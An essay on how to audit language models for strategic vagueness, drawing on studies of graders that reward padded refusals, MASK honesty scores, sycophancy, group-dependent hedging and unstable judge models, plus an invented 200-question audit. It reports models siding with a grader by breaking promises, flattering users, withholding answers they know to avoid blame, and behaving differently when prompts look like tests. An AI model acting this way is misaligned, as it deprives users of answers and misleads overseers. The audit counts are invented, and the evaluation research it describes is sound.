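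The wording of a reply can't show which of these causes produced it. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, includes a prompt for a judge model to check whether a reply shows "strategic vagueness". The prompt gives "Many factors could be involved" as an example of an evasive reply, but the same words would be a fair answer to someone who asks why airfares rise. The judge receives only the question and the reply, which don't show what the model could have answered or whether a different penalty would have changed the reply.

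Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem either. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models why they had answered "Unknown" to true-or-false questions. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models' explanation was that nobody could answer the question, although they could answer many of these questions themselves. Anthropic's rule against epistemic cowardice applies only to deliberate vagueness, so checking whether a model follows it takes experiments.

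### How graders come to reward vagueness

In *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026), five language models graded predictions of how historical figures would react to new situations. Grades ran from 1 to 5, with 1 covering both refusals and wrong predictions. Gulaya later searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot confirm" and found 192 refusals in replies about the figures the predicting model had the least knowledge of. Most scored close to 1, but 9.4% scored 2 or more and 3.1% scored 3 or more. The judges tended to give higher scores to refusals that also recited related facts or named what was missing, including one that scored 2.80.

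Longer replies also scored higher when the model had no information about the person, with a correlation of 0.60. The model filled these replies with hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question. When it had relevant facts, the correlation almost disappeared. Some models gained more from such replies than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 21% of questions, and 26% of its abstentions scored 2 or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 7.5%, and 14% of its abstentions did.

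Scoring a refusal above a wrong prediction is reasonable, but a plain "I don't know" usually scored about 1, while a padded one could score almost 3. A developer who trained a model on these grades would teach it to pad its refusals. It is less clear what the judges were rewarding, since refusals that quoted facts from a memory system scored no higher than other refusals from the same system. Gulaya also worked alone and designed the method under test, whose advantage looks too small when refusals are graded generously. Someone without a stake in the method should repeat the check.

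A benchmark's scoring can also reward evasion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models lie under pressure. The researchers first give a model a task that gives it a reason to state something false, then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. They count a statement in the task that contradicts that belief as a lie, and record a noncommittal reply such as "some people say" separately as evasion. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%.

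On MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, for an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model in the published comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of that score came from evasion, refusal or the lack of a stable belief. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Not counting evasion as lying makes sense in a test of lying, especially since a model may be right to decline a request for a false press release, but the score alone would be a poor training target. MASK's separate records are more useful to an auditor, because if a model consistently states a belief when asked neutrally but evades under pressure, it can't be evading out of ignorance.

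Graders can avoid these problems by specifying which doubts a good reply should express. HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades replies to health questions against detailed criteria, has a hedging theme that covers both needless hedging and missing caution. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes an item in which a user demands the "final cause" of a headache and refuses to give more information. No honest reply can name one cause, so a vague answer is appropriate. In a similar medical test in *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a user asks whether saffron tea treats mild depression. A reply loses 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as antidepressants and gains 7 for discussing the clinical trials and their uncertainty, so a reply that says only "It depends on many factors" would neither lose the 10 points nor gain the 7.

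Even physicians disagree about such grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when missing information could have settled the question. Uncertainty that more information could not resolve had no measurable effect. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained, but given these findings, an auditor looking for needless hedging should choose questions that include all the relevant information.

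### Models that side with the grader

These grading errors matter more if a model learns to act on what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of a version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

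| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions followed the grader, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A model that followed its leadership would have broken the promise more often in the last column. The models also increasingly sided with the grader on coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, as training went on.

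These results concern promises and code, so they don't show that reinforcement learning makes models hedge, but they suggest how it could. If a late version of such a model believed that its grader penalized definite errors but not vague replies, it would presumably become vaguer. An auditor could test this in the same way, by training one copy on documents that describe such a grader and another on documents that describe a grader that penalizes empty hedges.

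### Demanding a best guess

The simplest test is to take the questions a model declined to answer, require an answer, and count how many it gets right. Ling and colleagues did this with two sets of true-or-false logic questions. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, although every question had a right answer. After the researchers removed the option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right.

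Blind guessing would get 50%, so the models didn't know all of these answers. If they knew a share k and guessed the rest, their accuracy would be

k + (1 − k)/2

which equals 0.66 when k is 0.32. By this estimate, they knew the answer to about a third of the questions on which they had chosen "Unknown".

Blame avoidance is an unlikely explanation, because replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". In 40.6% of the cases where models abstained, a separate model judged that their written reasoning had reached the right answer. The extra option made almost no difference on most of the multiple-choice tests. These results suggest that the form of the question led models to make poor use of knowledge they had.

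A correct answer from a model that was forced to answer doesn't prove that it should have answered when it could decline. If a model is 66% accurate and earns 1 point for a correct answer, its expected score from answering is positive when an error loses 1 point (0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32) but negative when an error loses 3 (0.66 − 3 × 0.34 = −0.36). Declining was mostly justified in one case from Moon's results. With a 50% threshold and the line that names "I abstain" as a reply, the final OLMo 3 model put 483 of 500 questions below the threshold, and it got 32% of those right when it had to answer them.

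An auditor can also remove the correct answer instead of the option to decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Abstention rose for every model, but the rise was clear for only two after correcting for multiple comparisons. Abstention varied much more between models, ranging from 0% to 63% when the correct answer was present. A model's abstention rate may therefore depend more on its general habits than on whether the correct answer is among the options.

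### Comparing abstentions with the model's own confidence

A forced-answer test shows how many right answers a model withheld, but any cautious model withholds some. To find out whether the model declined the wrong questions, an auditor can compare them with the same number of questions on which it was least confident. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions, and 18 of its forced answers to those questions are right. If only 10 of its 40 least confident answers are right, it withheld 8 more right answers than it would have by declining those 40 instead, or 20 more per 100 abstentions. Because the model declines 40 questions either way, the difference can't come from extra caution.

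Moon's comparison with P(True) shows how much such a result can vary. The models withheld an average of about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than P(True), but the difference ranged from 19 more to 29 fewer. The average excess was about 1 when Moon counted only answers that stayed the same between prompts, and about 15 when Moon graded the answer from each reply. Compared with P(IK), which estimates the chance of success before the model answers, the models withheld an average of about 6 fewer right answers.

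A single comparison of this kind is weak evidence about one model. A large excess also shows only that something besides measured confidence affects which questions the model declines. The cause could be a rule, a quirk of wording, avoidance of a penalty or a poor confidence estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) goes further by fitting a statistical model that predicts abstention from confidence, question difficulty and features of the question's text. An auditor could add the question's subject or the user's identity to see whether either predicts abstention when confidence is the same.

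### Changing who asks and who is named

To separate the remaining causes, an auditor can change one detail of the prompt that has no bearing on the right answer. For example, Gringras's medical questions were asked once by a patient and once by a doctor. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models Reddit posts in which people described a conflict or an unpopular opinion. One version of the prompt asked the model to comment on the narrator's conduct or opinion, and the other presented the same post as the user's own message.

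When the post came from the user, models dropped many of the criticisms they had made of the narrator, from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. On opinions, models often switched to taking no position. GPT-5 took no stance on 17.6% of the opinions it had disagreed with in the other version and 23.5% of those it had partly agreed with.

Telling the models about the user's mood strengthened this effect in most of them. When told the user was angry, GPT-4o replaced disagreement with no stance 63 percentage points more often. That figure is based on few cases, because GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the 400 opinions.

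The models could evidently form a judgment, so ignorance can't explain most of these shifts. But only the version about a narrator included a request for an evaluation. Some models may have held back out of ordinary tact, because the user had not asked to be judged. An auditor could remove this ambiguity by ending the two versions with matching questions, such as "Was this person wrong?" and "Was I wrong?"

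Auditors can test whether a policy of neutrality is neutral in practice by changing the group named in a question. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 23 questions about basic rights for each of 205 national and ethnic groups. A typical question was whether people from a given country should have the right to return to it. They counted a reply as a hedge if it raised an opposing view, even briefly, unless it did so only to refute that view. Hedging in this political sense means balancing two sides rather than expressing doubt about a fact.

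Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, and the other proprietary models did so for 2.4% to 10.7%. No model hedged on slavery or torture, and the models hedged most on questions about taking part in elections. In four of the seven models, the rate of hedging depended significantly on which group the question named. One model affirmed outright that one group has the right to return, but for another group it added a section of arguments against that right.

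The evidence that hedging depends on the group is strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro but thinner for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged for only about five of the 205 groups, too few for the statistical test to be reliable. When the question began "Given their history", hedging depended on the group in all seven models. A model that hedges about a universal right for some groups and not for others isn't applying one neutral rule, but it may be repeating the disputes in its training text rather than avoiding blame.

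A swap is hard to interpret if it changes two things at once. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model's abstention rate on neutral evidence rose by 41 percentage points when the user insisted on a claim. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counted as an abstention. The model may have reacted to the pressure or just answered the new request.

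The most direct test for blame avoidance is to change who is penalized for an error while keeping the user's loss the same. A prompt might state that wrong answers count against the assistant in one version and against a data supplier in the other. A large difference in how often the model gives noncommittal answers would be hard to explain by doubt or neutrality. Finding no difference would prove less, because most models barely respond to penalties stated in a prompt. A model could ignore the stated penalty and still have a habit of vagueness from earlier training. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing the model's beliefs through training may expose that habit better, but it requires permission to train copies of the model.

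### Deciding what counts as noncommittal

All these tests depend on sorting replies into categories, which researchers define differently. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts "Most likely red" as an answer because it gives a best guess. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes software for spotting evasive replies by politicians, separates open non-replies from ambivalent ones. If someone asks, "Have you seen my chocolates?", "I don't know" is an open non-reply, while "The children were in your room this morning" is ambivalent because it hints at an answer without giving one. An audit of vagueness needs to keep these apart, since an assistant that openly declines at least lets the user know to look elsewhere.

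A reply can also both abstain and answer. Lim and colleagues recorded abstaining and answering separately and found 180 replies from one model, Qwen 3.5, that did both. Of these, 173 rejected a false premise in the question, so counting them as hedges would have made the model look much more evasive than it was.

Many abstentions are not stated explicitly. Under a 75% threshold, Moon's main grader counted 20.4% of replies as abstentions, but only 12.7% declared this in the first sentence. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared, so a program that searched for phrases like "I don't know" would have found almost none of them. Some of these replies weren't evasive. About a quarter of the final OLMo 3 model's undeclared abstentions had reached the length limit before giving an answer.

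Searching for hedging words has the opposite weakness, because people also hedge to be polite. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, which counts hedging as a sign of openness, used a model to rewrite comments that told people they were in the wrong. The rewrites were meant to be more receptive but keep the verdict, and 97.9% of them kept it, yet they scored higher on standard measures of sycophancy. Readers preferred the rewrites, especially when the original comment came from a person. An auditor should therefore record separately whether a reply takes a position and how gently it does so, as Li and colleagues did.

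Models that act as judges can also be unstable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine judge models on tasks that included rating how much political replies hedge. Across all tasks, 2–9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to the prompt. On a yes-or-no version of the hedging task, 54% of verdicts changed when a challenger claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. On a five-point version, the same challenge moved 32% of verdicts by at least two points.

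The study used only 50 pairs of political prompts, with no agreed right answers, so it can't show whether the judges' first verdicts on hedging were better than their later ones. On tasks with right answers, pressure usually made the verdicts worse. An auditor should use several judges and never let them see arguments from the model under audit. Initial disagreement between judges was the best inexpensive warning sign in the study, so people should first check the replies on which judges initially disagreed.

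A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model's reasoning treats a stated conflict between users and a grader as a trap, then sides with the users because it expects evaluators to reward that. They chose these examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how often this happens. A prompt that announces a penalty for vague answers might also look like a test. Auditors can reduce this risk by using questions that resemble real customer messages and checking whether the assistant is equally vague in records of ordinary use.

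### A worked audit of 200 questions

The counts in this example are invented. An auditor tests four travel assistants on 200 yes-or-no questions about refunds. Half the questions concern the airline's own tickets and half concern a rival's. The correct answer is "yes" half the time, so blind guessing would get 50%. For the customer, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one loses 3 and a vague one is worth 0, so the threshold for answering is 75% confidence. The auditor states these stakes in the prompt and adds that wrong answers will count against the assistant in a review.

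In the free run, each assistant can reply as it likes. Each of the four gives 120 definite answers, of which 108 are right, and 80 vague ones. An audit using only this run would show no difference between them.

In the forced run, the assistants must answer "yes" or "no" to every question, and the auditor also obtains each assistant's P(True) for its answers. The 120 definite answers stay the same. In the changed-penalty run, the assistants can be vague again, but wrong answers now count against the supplier of the fare data, while the customer's stakes stay the same.

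| Assistant | Vague replies about the rival (of 80) | Right when forced (of the same 80) | Right among its 80 least confident answers | Vague replies when the supplier takes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 42 | 41 | 79 |
| B | 39 | 72 | 62 | 82 |
| C | 78 | 72 | 62 | 80 |
| D | 42 | 72 | 62 | 31 |

Repeating the free run unchanged gives between 76 and 84 vague replies. A judge that changed 2–9% of its verdicts would relabel 4 to 18 of the 200 replies. The auditor therefore ignores small differences and has two people check the labels.

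Assistant A was really in doubt, since its forced answers to the questions it had evaded were barely better than coin tosses. If it had instead declined the questions it was least confident about, its forced answers to those would have been almost as uninformative. In the free run, its customers score 108 − 12 × 3 = 72 points. If it had answered everything, it would have got 150 right and 50 wrong, and they would have scored 150 − 50 × 3 = 0. It was right not to commit, though a plain "I don't know" would have been more helpful than a vague reply.

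The other three assistants withheld answers they mostly knew. When forced to answer the questions they had been vague on, they got 90% right, the same share as in their definite answers. Answering everything would have raised the customers' total from 72 to 120. The assistants also chose poorly which answers to withhold. If each had withheld its 80 least confident answers instead, it would have withheld ten fewer right answers and made 2 errors instead of 12 in the rest. But we can't tell from the forced answers why the assistants were vague, since the results are identical for all three.

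Assistant B was equally vague about both airlines, and changing the penalty made no difference. The most likely explanation is that B uses its knowledge poorly, which the auditor could check by rewording the questions or removing any mention of a "can't tell" option. The results don't rule out that B learned a habit of vagueness from its graders that a sentence in the prompt doesn't affect.

Nearly all of C's vague replies concerned the rival, which suggests a rule against discussing other companies' tickets. The auditor should look for that rule in the airline's instructions and ask the developer about C's training. If the rule exists, C should tell customers that it can't discuss the rival's fares. The auditor can't tell from the counts whether the airline adopted such a rule out of fairness or fear of complaints.

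When the supplier took the penalty instead of assistant D, 51 of D's replies changed from vague to definite and 2 changed the other way. D had the same knowledge in both runs and its customers had the same amount to lose, so doubt and a fixed policy of neutrality can't explain the difference. Strategic noncommittal answering would produce this pattern. The auditor should repeat the test with other wordings and other named parties, because D may be reacting to the word "supplier" or may have learned to be cautious whenever a prompt mentions a review. If the difference persists, the auditor can conclude that a penalty on D makes it withhold answers that would benefit customers, even without knowing how D came to behave this way.
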